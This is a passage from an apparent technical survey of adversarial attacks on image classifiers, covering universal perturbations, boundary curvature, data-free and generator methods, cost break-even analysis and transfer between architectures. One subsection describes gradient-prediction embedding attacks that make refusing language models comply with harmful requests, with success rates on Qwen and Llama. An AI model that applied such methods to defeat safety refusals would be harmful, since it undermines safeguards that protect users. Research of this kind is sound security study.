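To measure how much the boundary's directions near different images have in common, the group computed the smallest perturbation r(x) for each of many images. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary where it reaches it, so it shows which way the boundary faces there. They scaled each vector to length 1, made the vectors the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how strongly the columns concentrate along a few perpendicular directions. A two-label linear classifier has only one singular value above zero, because all its columns are parallel.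 Points A and B give two equal singular values. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix with random columns fell slowly. Most of the boundary directions therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image.

They then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace of the 100 leading directions and added it to images that they had not used to find the subspace. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space. The subspace accounts for part of the effect, but an attacker still has to choose the vector well within that subspace to get from 38% to 85%. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST with FGSM perturbations, where random vectors from the five leading directions had an average fooling rate of 36%.

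Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that came close to testing the ReLU argument on its own. They began with a one-step attack that used the gradient at each image to push it towards the nearest other label. Next they kept using each image's own gradient but targeted the average of all other labels. Finally they removed the activation functions from their copy of the network and replaced maximum pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small patch, with averaging. This made the copy linear, so its gradients were the same for every image and the attack needed only one perturbation per label, which they then used against the original network.

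| Success rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient, nearest label | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Own gradient, average of other labels | 81.5% | 83.9% | 96.2% |
| Same gradients for every image | 87.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% |

On VGG-16, the attack succeeded about half as often when it ignored which units an image activates, but still more often than random perturbations, which succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time. On MNIST, the linear copy did slightly better than the image's own gradient, so the dependence on active units hardly mattered there. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between labels. On VGG-16, the fooling rate was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 labels and above 80% for 37.

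### Curved boundaries

A subspace of boundary directions explains less than it first seems to. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a bound for boundaries that are flat near each input. If the boundary directions lie in a subspace of m dimensions, and every input is at distance 1 from its boundary, some universal direction of length

√(e × m) / δ

works on all but a share δ of inputs, where e is 2.718. The growth with √m matches the √n in the example with n coordinates. For a deep network, however, m is typically larger than the number of labels. With m at 1,000 and δ at a fifth, the formula gives about 260 times the distance to the boundary, far more than the thirty or so that the CaffeNet figures suggest. The bound is an upper limit, so a shorter perturbation doesn't contradict it, but it leaves most of the networks' weakness unexplained.

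The analysis attributes the rest to curvature. Suppose the region with an input's label is a disc of radius 5, and the input lies 1 from the edge. The shortest way out has length 1, but moving at right angles to it, in either direction, also leaves the disc after a distance of √(5² − 4²) = 3. Beside a flat boundary, the same sideways movement would never change the label. A boundary that bends around the input in this way is positively curved. If the boundaries near many images bend around them along the same sideways direction, one vector can change all their labels, even when the shortest ways out point in unrelated directions. The theorem for this case gives a vector length of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, where κ is the curvature and m is now the number of dimensions in the shared curved subspace.

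Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the curvature of the decision boundary near 100 CIFAR-10 training images for LeNet, a small network, and kept the most positively curved directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. Random vectors from the subspace of boundary directions fooled it less often. On both LeNet and CaffeNet, the boundary was almost flat along random directions but strongly curved along universal perturbations from the group's earlier algorithm, even though that algorithm does not explicitly use curvature.

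These results make curvature a good explanation for LeNet, but it may matter less in other networks. Gupta and colleagues fitted flat surfaces to 81 boundaries between pairs of digits in an MNIST network, and 38 of the fits were close, with a predicted R² of at least 0.9. Their 46% success rate on VGG-16 also came from a method that does not model curvature.

### Directions tied to labels

Jetley and colleagues applied the curvature method to one label at a time and found that the shared directions have a consistent effect. Along one such direction in a CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting a faint pattern of diamond stripes turns almost any image into a "frog", including a picture of a deer. They plotted the frog score against the strength of the pattern for many images. The curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height, which means that the score is approximately

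G(strength of the pattern in the image) + H(everything else in the image).

Where the formula holds, the pattern's effect on the score doesn't depend on the rest of the image, so a perturbation along it will carry over from one image to the next. But the formula holds only for particular directions, and a per-input attack can also use any other direction that works on the image it is computed for.

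The network also uses these shared directions to classify ordinary images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the images' components along a few strongly curved directions, the networks in many cases classified them about as well as before. The flattest directions contributed almost nothing. A defender who made the network ignore the shared directions would therefore lose accuracy on clean images.

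A single perturbation can fool at most half of the images when a linear classifier has two equally common labels, but it can fool more when there are many labels and it pushes every image towards the same one. It can then fail only on images that already have that label or are too far from it. With 1,000 equally common labels, one image in 1,000 already has it.

Universal perturbations tend to push many images towards the same few labels, even when the attacker hasn't chosen a target. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from one label to another wherever the perturbation moved most images of the first label to the second. The graph fell into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows led to a single label. They suggested that these "dominant labels" occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from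 anywhere.

Nobody in that work measured the regions, but an older result from Goodfellow and colleagues gives the idea some indirect support. They fed pure noise to a CIFAR-10 network. Of the noise images that the network labelled with more than 50% confidence, it called 49.7% frogs and none airplanes. Labels can evidently take up very unequal shares of the input space, although random noise lies far from the photographs that an attacker would start from.

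Some shared directions may have more to do with edges and textures than with any label. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used the Jacobian of a hidden layer, which is the matrix of derivatives of each value in the layer with respect to each pixel. Multiplying this matrix by a small perturbation gives approximately the change in the layer. They stacked the matrices for 64 images and searched for the one perturbation that changed the layer most across all of them, without changing any pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 255. For an early layer of VGG-19, this perturbation fooled the network on 60% of 50,000 images. One computed from only 16 images still fooled it on 56%.

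Layers near the input gave the best perturbations, many of which looked like the patterns that edge-detecting units respond to. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbation fills the image with false edges. A larger change in the layer did not reliably mean a more successful perturbation. A later layer of VGG-19 changed about four times as much under its own perturbation, but that perturbation fooled the network on only 52% of images. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method by limiting how many pixels may change.

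### Perturbations that depend on their image

Another explanation is based on what the image and the perturbation each contribute, rather than on the boundary. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave VGG-19 an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together, and compared the logits. With a universal perturbation, the logits of the sum resembled those of the perturbation much more than those of the image. With a per-input perturbation, they resembled those of the image, even though the label was now wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, while a per-input one forms features only in combination with its image. On that account, a per-input perturbation fails on a second image because it no longer has the image it needs to form those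 features.

Their main analysis used one image and one target label, "sea lion", with further cases in a supplement. They present their explanation as an alternative to the one based on curvature, and note that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The two explanations may be compatible, since a direction with the same effect on every image would look like an independent feature in this test.

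Park, Wei and colleagues found in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) that a per-input perturbation can fail even on its own image if it is shifted. They moved perturbations sideways or vertically before adding them to images. After a shift of more than eight pixels, per-input perturbations made the model predict the target label no more often than chance (10%, with ten labels). Universal perturbations kept some of their effect.

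They also tested how much a network could learn from perturbations that were each shared by several images. They perturbed each training image towards a random label, gave it that label, trained a new network on the results and tested it on ordinary photographs. The new network could learn only from the perturbations, because the pictures no longer matched their labels. Its accuracy was 74.5% when each perturbation was made for one image, 57.1% for two, 61.3% for four, 34.3% for sixteen and 19.1% for 256. A per-input attack evidently uses many faint patterns that are associated with the target label, and most of them are lost when the same perturbation has to work on a few dozen images.

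### Why training might produce shared directions

A ReLU network's gradient can point in different directions at different inputs. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) construct a two-layer ReLU network for data in k clusters, with one hidden unit per cluster. Each cluster has one of two labels, and the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular to one another and lie at distance √d from the origin, where d is the number of input dimensions. Each input activates only its own cluster's unit, so the gradient points in a different direction in each cluster. Changing this network's predicted label requires an ℓ2 perturbation longer than √d/8.

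Training doesn't find this network. Frei and colleagues prove that if gradient descent with vanishingly small steps fits the training data, it converges to a network that one vector fools on nearly all new inputs. The vector is proportional to

y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k,

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ is its label, +1 or −1. The attacker subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. When both labels are common, its length is of order √(d/k). Leaving constants aside, that is 10 for 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, against 100 for the robust network. The trained network has non-linear units but is as exposed as a linear classifier, because it responds to the directions of all k clusters at every input.

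An earlier theorem in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) covered only the training examples, and only datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions. In their experiments, the same vector also changed the labels of almost all examples in much larger datasets. Both proofs concern two-layer networks and tidy artificial data, so they suggest a possible mechanism for photographs and deep networks but don't guarantee that it applies. The outcome may also depend on the type of unit. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) conjectures that training with a modified ReLU would make separate units learn separate clusters and give a robust network.

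Adversarial training appears to weaken the shared directions. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their MNIST measurements on an adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly and none of the 81 boundaries was close to flat. Random vectors from the five leading directions had an average fooling rate of 1.7%, down from 36%. Gupta and colleagues infer that no single vector could fool such a network on many images. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a random vector is a weak attack (on CaffeNet it reached 38%, compared with 85% for an optimised one) and an adversarially trained network also resists perturbations made for a single input.

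## Paying once for many inputs: universal perturbations and trained generators

Decision boundaries near different images have directions in common, so an attacker can do the heavy computation once and reuse the result. The simplest example is the universal perturbation v, which the attacker adds to every later input without computing a gradient. Other methods do less in advance, such as finding a good starting point or training a network that outputs perturbations, and leave a little computation for each input.

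### The 2017 algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues search for a v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε that changes the label of at least a chosen share of images, the target fooling rate. Their algorithm works on a set of m images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x and classify x + v. If the label already differs from the label of x, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v to find the smallest extra push that changes the label.
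4. Add that push to v. If v is now larger than ε, project it back to the permitted size, which under an ℓ2 bound means shortening the whole vector.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on all m images. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through the images again.

In the two-point example with f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) − 1, DeepFool finds the push (−0.5, 0) for A = (1.5, 0), and this becomes v. Adding v to B = (0, 1.5) does not change f there, so the algorithm finds a push for B as well, (0, −0.5), and v becomes (−0.5, −0.5). This v moves both points onto the boundary, and DeepFool's slight lengthening takes them across. Under an ℓ2 bound of 0.6, however, v is too long, and the projection shortens it to (−0.42, −0.42). Neither label changes now, although the previous v changed A's label. Because a projection can undo progress in this way, the loop may never reach its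 target.

The algorithm stops at a v that is good enough and does not look for the smallest one, so the order of the images affects the result. Five random orders produced five nearly perpendicular perturbations for GoogLeNet. An attacker can therefore prepare several in advance, and a defender who filters out one still has to deal with the others.

For ImageNet networks, the group used 10,000 training images, ten per label, and set ε to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On 50,000 images not used in the computation, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The rates on the 10,000 training images were within two percentage points of these. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per label, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still fooled it on more than 30% of new images.

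Researchers have since replaced the DeepFool loop with a direct search for the v that raises the average loss most:

maximise (1/n) × Σᵢ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε.

A 2020 method known as SPGD does this with gradient steps, each computed on a small batch of images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, add a complication that makes each batch harder. Before every update of v, their method, DM-UAP, takes ten steps that adjust the network's weights and ten that adjust the images, all of them to lower the loss. The update then has to raise the loss from this lower level. Their results, beside those of the 2017 algorithm, are:

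| Network | 2017 algorithm, 10,000 images | DM-UAP, 10,000 images | DM-UAP, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.3% (on CaffeNet) | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 93.3% | 88.1% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

The last column matters most for the effort an attack takes, because a few hundred photographs now work nearly as well as 10,000. It is harder to say how far the field has moved. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the 2017 algorithm with 500 images, it fooled GoogLeNet on only 15.9% of images, about half the original figure. With 10,000 images, their run reached 55.0%, compared with the original 78.9%, so their version of the older algorithm may be weak.

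Stronger perturbations also take longer to compute. On VGG-16, SPGD took 28 minutes and reached a fooling rate of 92.8%, while DM-UAP took 2 hours and 21 minutes and reached 98.4%.

### When the setup pays for itself

Suppose the 2017 algorithm makes P passes over m images, and each run of DeepFool takes c units of computation. Computing the universal perturbation v then takes at most P × m × c units. Attacking N inputs one at a time with DeepFool takes N × c units, so the two approaches break even after at most P × m inputs. For five passes over 10,000 images, that is 50,000 inputs. The true figure is lower because the algorithm skips every image that v already fools. If it skips half on average, the break-even point is 25,000.

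A universal perturbation fails on some inputs where a per-input attack would succeed. If it works on a share s of inputs, an attacker who needs every input can try v first and run DeepFool on the rest, at a total cost of P × m × c + (1 − s) × N × c. This equals N × c when

N = P × m / s.

The break-even point rises from 50,000 inputs to about 64,000 at a fooling rate of 78%, and to about 53,000 at 93.7%. The formula also holds for an attacker who wants a certain number of successes from any inputs, as long as DeepFool always succeeds.

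Measured times support a similar conclusion. Mopuri and Garg (2017) ran the 2017 algorithm on GoogLeNet for *Fast Feature Fool*, and it took 13,781 seconds, or nearly four hours. DeepFool needed about 0.8 seconds per image on that network, so the setup took as long as attacking about 17,000 images one at a time, or about 22,000 after the correction for failures. This is a rough estimate because the two timings come from different machines.

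DeepFool is also a slow attack to compare against. It looks for the smallest perturbation, which an attacker who may change every pixel by 10 doesn't need. FGSM took a tenth of the time on GoogLeNet. If it succeeded as often as DeepFool, the break-even point would be near 220,000 images.

None of this arithmetic accounts for the size of the perturbation. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation has roughly thirty times the ℓ2 norm of one made for a single image. If the attacker's bound lies between those two norms, computing a universal perturbation isn't worthwhile, however many inputs there are. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses a universal perturbation to protect pictures from editing by image generators. It acknowledges that a shared perturbation is more likely to leave visible artefacts than one fitted to its picture.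 It tests ε values of 8/255, 10/255 and 16/255, and finds that at the first two its perturbation is about as hard to see as the image-specific ones.

Besides saving compute, a universal perturbation lets the attacker prepare an attack without having the input beforehand. *LAMP* (2026) computes universal perturbations for language models that accept several images at once, assuming the attacker controls neither how many of the images carry the perturbation nor the order in which they arrive. This attacker cannot run PGD on the final input, however much compute is available. The equivalent in text is a fixed suffix that an attacker can add to many prompts.

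### Perturbations computed without data

Mopuri and Garg removed the need for a set of images. Without images there are no labels to change, so they maximise the activity inside the network instead. Their method feeds the perturbation alone to the network and minimises

−log(a₁ × a₂ × … × a_K),

where aᵢ is the average output of layer i after its ReLU units. The idea is that a pattern that drives every layer hard will also do so on top of a photograph, and will drown out the features that the network needs. Multiplying the averages forces all the layers to respond, since one layer near zero would spoil the product. Pixels soon reach the limit of ±10, after which further steps change little, so every 300 steps the method shrinks the perturbation to half its range and carries on.

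The method took 128 seconds on GoogLeNet, about a hundredth of the time the 2017 algorithm took, and fooled the network on 56.4% of images. By the same rough comparison, it becomes faster overall than running DeepFool on each image after fewer than 300 images.

In an actual attack, the perturbation is added to an image whose pixel values are far larger than its own. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, account for this in their method, GD-UAP, by adding the perturbation to random noise with the average and range of real photographs. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that the network already responds to a half-finished universal perturbation much as it does to a picture. The network labelled one such perturbation "safe" as a whole,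 but labelled regions within it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, adds noise to the current perturbation, cuts out random regions, enlarges them and uses them as training images, giving more weight to those that the perturbation affects least.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool (2017) | GD-UAP with noise (2018) | GD-UAP with real images (2018) | PSP-UAP (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
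| AlexNet or CaffeNet | 80.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 96.3% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-152 | not tested | 37.3% | 66.7% | 85.7% |

On four of the five networks, all but AlexNet, a perturbation made in 2025 without any photographs beats one made by the 2017 algorithm with 10,000 photographs.

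Because GD-UAP's objective doesn't use labels, it also works on networks that don't classify whole images. Mopuri and colleagues tested it on networks that assign each pixel to an object, measuring accuracy by the overlap between predicted and true regions. The overlap fell from 46.2% to 10.4% on one such network, and from 65.5% to 39.1% on a stronger one. An attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image reduced both to about 4%, so the shared perturbation was only slightly less effective on the weaker network but much less effective on the stronger one.

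None of the three methods is entirely data-free. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of the perturbation to save, and Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 from an unrelated collection. Lee and colleagues chose their settings using ImageNet training images. An attacker could easily find 1,000 unrelated photographs, but tuning on the target's own training data is a bigger departure from being data-free.

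### One perturbation per label, straight from the weights

The class-wise method of Gupta and colleagues involves no search at all. It uses their linear copy of the network, the one without activation functions, which has one vector of weights uⱼ for each label j. The perturbation for images with label j is then

ε × sign(average of the other labels' vectors − uⱼ).

Computing all the vectors takes one backward pass per label. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, that is about as much compute as 2,000 forward passes. The method needs no images and has no settings to tune. With ε at 10, it fooled five ImageNet networks at rates of 34% to 52%.

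The attacker has to know which label the network gives each image to pick the right perturbation. This isn't necessary when the attacker only wants to avoid one label. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a filter for indecent pictures, where the attacker can add that label's perturbation to every image.

The next table gives break-even points for several setups on VGG-16. The calculation treats a gradient step as three forward passes and assumes that the per-input attack always succeeds. It uses 20 passes over the images for SPGD and DM-UAP, and the maximum of 10,000 rounds, with ten image regions in each, for PSP-UAP.

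| Setup | Forward passes in advance | Fooling rate | Inputs to beat FGSM | Inputs to beat 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD, 10,000 images | 600,000 | 92.8% | 216,000 | 5,400 |
| DM-UAP, 500 images | 630,000 | 96.8% | 217,000 | 5,400 |
| PSP-UAP, no images | 400,000 | 96.3% | 138,000 | 3,500 |
| SPGD, 500 images | 30,000 | 73.1% | 13,700 | 340 |
| Class-wise, no images | 2,000 | 46.0% | 1,450 | 36 |

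DM-UAP with 500 images uses about as much compute as SPGD with 10,000, so the attacker is in effect using compute to make up for having less data. The choice of per-input attack for comparison matters even more than the choice of setup. An ordinary network seldom survives more than a few gradient steps, so the FGSM column is more realistic for undefended models. Against such a model, an attacker with gradients and a few thousand inputs saves little or no compute by preparing a strong universal perturbation.

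### A shared starting point, refined for each input

Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, combine a universal perturbation with a per-input attack. They look for a v that becomes a good perturbation after one more gradient step on the image at hand. To find it, they take a batch of images B and make a trial step,

v′ = v + α × ∇L(B + v),

and then judge the result on a second batch B′, changing the original v so that the trial step would have ended somewhere better:

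v ← v + β × ∇L(B′ + v′).

Here α and β are step sizes. Since v′ depends on v, the gradient in the second formula has to pass through the gradient in the first, which adds a backward pass to each round.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8 out of 255, and used only 100 images for the setup. These are some of the accuracies that remained on the test set:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | Universal perturbation | Meta perturbation and one step |
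|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 92.6% | 29.3% | 88.9% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 41.4% | 45.8% | 20.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.4% | 35.5% | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1% | 32.8% | 45.8% | 16.3% |

With so few images, the 2017 algorithm barely affects VGG-11, while the meta perturbation improves the attack on every network. On ResNet-18, ten images were enough to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points more than FGSM did.

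The attacker must still compute a gradient step for each input, as with FGSM, and still needs a model's gradients at the time of the attack. The setup makes the one-step attack stronger, so the natural comparison is with PGD run for two or three steps, which needs no setup and takes as much compute as six or nine forward passes per image. Yuan and colleagues compared their method only with FGSM and a universal perturbation, so it remains unclear how many steps the method saves.

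### Generator networks

*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), an early paper on networks trained to output perturbations, contrasts these networks with optimisers and gradient-step attacks, which run passes through the target model for every image. A generator needs those passes only during its own training. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) also proposes a generator because optimisation is slow and handles one image at a time.

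*Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) describes a typical design in two parts. An encoder E compresses the image x to a short list of numbers, and a decoder D expands the list into a pattern the size of the image. The perturbation is

δ = ε × tanh(D(E(x))).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than ε, and the attack needs no projection. To train the generator, the attacker adds δ to each training image, runs the result through a network whose weights stay fixed, and minimises

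max(score of the right label − highest other score, −κ).

This is close to the penalty in the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the gradient adjusts the generator's weights instead of a single image. The number κ sets how far the wrong label must lead before the generator stops improving on a given image.

Other generators differ mainly in what they add to this. The 2018 paper also trains a discriminator, a second network, to tell altered images from real ones, and uses its classifications to make the generator's output look natural. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) attacks models for several tasks at once. When the models all receive the same image, one encoder processes it once, and a separate decoder produces the perturbation for each task. *NAG* (2017) gives its generator ten random numbers and no image. The generator outputs a universal perturbation, and new random numbers produce a different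 one. In the comparison by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, NAG's perturbations had an average fooling rate of 87.1% over five networks, compared with 82.5% for the 2017 algorithm. DM-UAP, which optimises the perturbation directly, has since reached 95.9%.

Once trained, an image-based generator takes one forward pass per input, through the generator and not the target. If the two networks are of similar size, this saves two of the three forward passes that FGSM takes, and 119 of the 120 that 40-step PGD takes. Suppose training makes 20 passes over 10,000 images and each image takes six forward passes, three for each network. Training then takes 1.2 million forward passes. The generator saves that many after about 10,000 inputs compared with PGD, but only after 600,000 compared with FGSM. Both figures would be higher if any of the generator's perturbations failed. Gupta and colleagues left generators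 out of their timings because generators, though very quick to produce perturbations, take much longer to train for a new target.

### Predicting the gradient

The newest variant keeps the per-input gradient step and replaces its most expensive part. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, fit a linear map from a network's internal values to the gradient at its input:

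gradient ≈ A × h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the list of values at one hidden layer, and A and b come from a regression on examples whose true gradients the attacker has computed. The attack runs the model forward as far as that layer, applies the map and takes an FGSM step along the signs of the result. In an idealised network of unlimited width, a linear map of this kind is the best possible predictor. For real networks the paper relies on experiments.

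These experiments concern language models that refuse harmful requests. The attack alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts the words of a prompt, and succeeds if the model then complies. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempts per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5. Removing the backward pass could account for a threefold gain at most, and stopping the forward pass partway through the model helps explain the rest. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successful attacks per second still rose from 0.65 to 4.11, the paper's headline gain of 532%.

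| Model | FGSM, true gradient | FGSM, predicted | 10-step PGD, true gradient | 10-step PGD, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

Taking ten steps works far better than taking one when the gradients are true, but when they are predicted, the extra steps help little or do harm. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors compound. The method therefore suits someone who wants many successes from a large pool of prompts, such as a developer collecting training examples. An attacker with one particular prompt would do better to compute the true gradient.

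The predictions work despite being surprisingly crude. In a controlled test on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradient had the right sign for only 59% to 65% of the numbers in the input. If all the numbers mattered equally, getting 61% of the signs right would have about a fifth of the effect of getting them all right, because the wrong changes would cancel most of the correct ones. That can still be enough for an attack to succeed when the effect is added up over thousands of numbers.

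Fitting the map for that test took between 159 and 260 seconds, and an attacker would have to attack 1,280 to 2,113 prompts to save that much time. The larger of the paper's two test sets had only 294 prompts, so fitting took more time than the attack saved. The results were also less consistent on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. FGSM with predicted gradients succeeded on 4% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 22% for true gradients, and on none for the other two models.

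### Data, a model and a target that stays the same

All of these methods except the class-wise one need some data, if only to choose settings. Those that compute on images work best when the images resemble what the target will receive. Mopuri and Garg ran the 2017 algorithm against ImageNet networks using photographs of places instead of ImageNet images. The fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 28.2%, compared with 78.9% when the algorithm used ImageNet images, and was half the rate of their data-free method. The mismatch mattered less on CaffeNet, where the rate was 73.1%. An attacker who knows little about the target's inputs may therefore do better with a data-free method than with images that don't resemble those inputs.

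The attacker also needs a model to compute against. For most of these methods, it can be a surrogate, since universal perturbations often work on networks other than the one they were computed on. But gradient prediction requires access to the target model itself, because it uses that model's internal values for every input.

Finally, the target has to stay the same for long enough to make the setup worthwhile. Ciosek and colleagues state that an attacker must refit the map for each combination of model, layer, objective and kind of prompt. In practice, a map sometimes carries over to another benchmark. One fitted on JailbreakBench succeeded on 20.7% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 12.6% for one fitted on HarmBench itself. But the attacker may have to repeat the whole fitting process for a new version of the model.

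Retraining a network on universal perturbations gave limited protection when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it on VGG-F. They computed ten perturbations, added one of them to each training image with a probability of one half, and trained the network for five more passes over the data. They then computed a new perturbation for the updated network. It fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining, and the error rate on clean images rose slightly. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. They tested only perturbations computed for the updated network, not how well the old one still worked. An attacker who recomputes the perturbation must repeat the setup computation and spread it over the inputs that arrive before the next update.

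## Attacking without the model's weights: surrogates and queries

Companies that sell access to a model rarely publish its weights, so an attacker has to compute the gradient on a surrogate model or estimate it from the target's outputs. In their basic forms, both approaches still run a new optimisation for every input. Attacks computed on a surrogate fail more often than attacks computed with the target's weights, and estimating the gradient requires extra queries to the target.

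### Computing the perturbation on a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on the surrogate and sends the resulting image to the target. The attack can work even when the two models have different weights. In the four-pixel example, the target's weights are 2, −3, 1 and −2, and its sum for the image is 0.3. Suppose the surrogate's weights are 1, −1, 2 and −3. The signs agree for every pixel, so FGSM on the surrogate gives the same perturbation as FGSM on the target, and the target's label changes.

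Suppose the surrogate has the wrong sign for the third pixel. With ε at 0.05, its perturbation lowers the target's sum by 0.3 instead of 0.4. The sum is then exactly zero, which still counts as label A, so the attack narrowly fails. If the second pixel has the wrong sign instead, the sum falls by only 0.1 at the same ε, and the attacker would need an ε of more than 0.15 to change the label. An attacker can therefore make up for a poor surrogate with a larger perturbation.

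Real networks agree to some extent because those trained on similar pictures learn to respond to similar patterns. Park and colleagues found support for this when they trained a network on another network's per-input perturbations. The new network could then classify ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must have contained patterns useful to both networks.

### Differences in architecture, data and class balance

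In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how well universal perturbations transfer between six networks trained on ImageNet. Each row below gives the fooling rates of a perturbation computed on one network, first on that network and then on the other five:

| Computed on | Same network | Average of the other five | Best of the other five | Worst of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 73.1% (VGG-19) | 55.8% (CaffeNet) |
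| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 73.5% (VGG-16) | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 71.8% (CaffeNet) | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% (VGG-F) | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) | 45.5% (VGG-19) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 46.2% (VGG-F) | 39.2% (VGG-16) |

The VGG-19 perturbation fooled every other network on more than 53% of images, while the GoogLeNet perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 39.2%. Transfer was best between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. A perturbation's success on its surrogate was a poor guide to its success on other networks. Of the six perturbations, VGG-19's had the lowest fooling rate on its own network but was among the two best on the others.

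All six networks learned from the same images, so the table shows only the effect of architecture. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, also varied the data. They trained 72 networks to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. The networks differed in the source of their photographs (Bing or Google), in architecture (AlexNet, ResNet-18 or VGG-11) and in class balance, which ranged from equal numbers to four images of one class for every image of the other. The surrogate could match the target or differ from it in each of these three respects, which gave eight cases. The study ran about 13,000 tests.

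What mattered most was whether the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. When it didn't, most of the attacks hardly ever worked, even though the perturbations could be large enough to degrade the picture visibly. Alecci and colleagues also tried six simple edits that use no model, such as blurring the image or drawing a black box on it. These beat the computed attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, and most often when the architectures differed. The best computed attack was designed specifically to transfer.

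When the target's training data contained few examples of a class, attackers could easily disguise images of that class as the common one, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data, but the reverse was very difficult. This is a problem for malware detectors, because malicious files are usually the rarer class and attackers want them to pass as ordinary files.

The evidence on how the source of the training photographs affects transfer is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. The sources were mismatched in both cases, so the comparison shows that the direction can matter but not how much a mismatch reduces success. The study also covers only two-class tasks and older architectures. Attacks transferred better on the harder task of telling men from women than on telling bicycles from motorbikes,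 where the networks made almost no mistakes.

More recent networks are often transformers, which split the image into patches and compute how the patches relate. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found that perturbations computed on convolutional networks, the older design, did poorly against transformers, while those computed on transformers could transfer to convolutional networks. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would therefore do better with a transformer as the surrogate.

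### Overfitting to the surrogate

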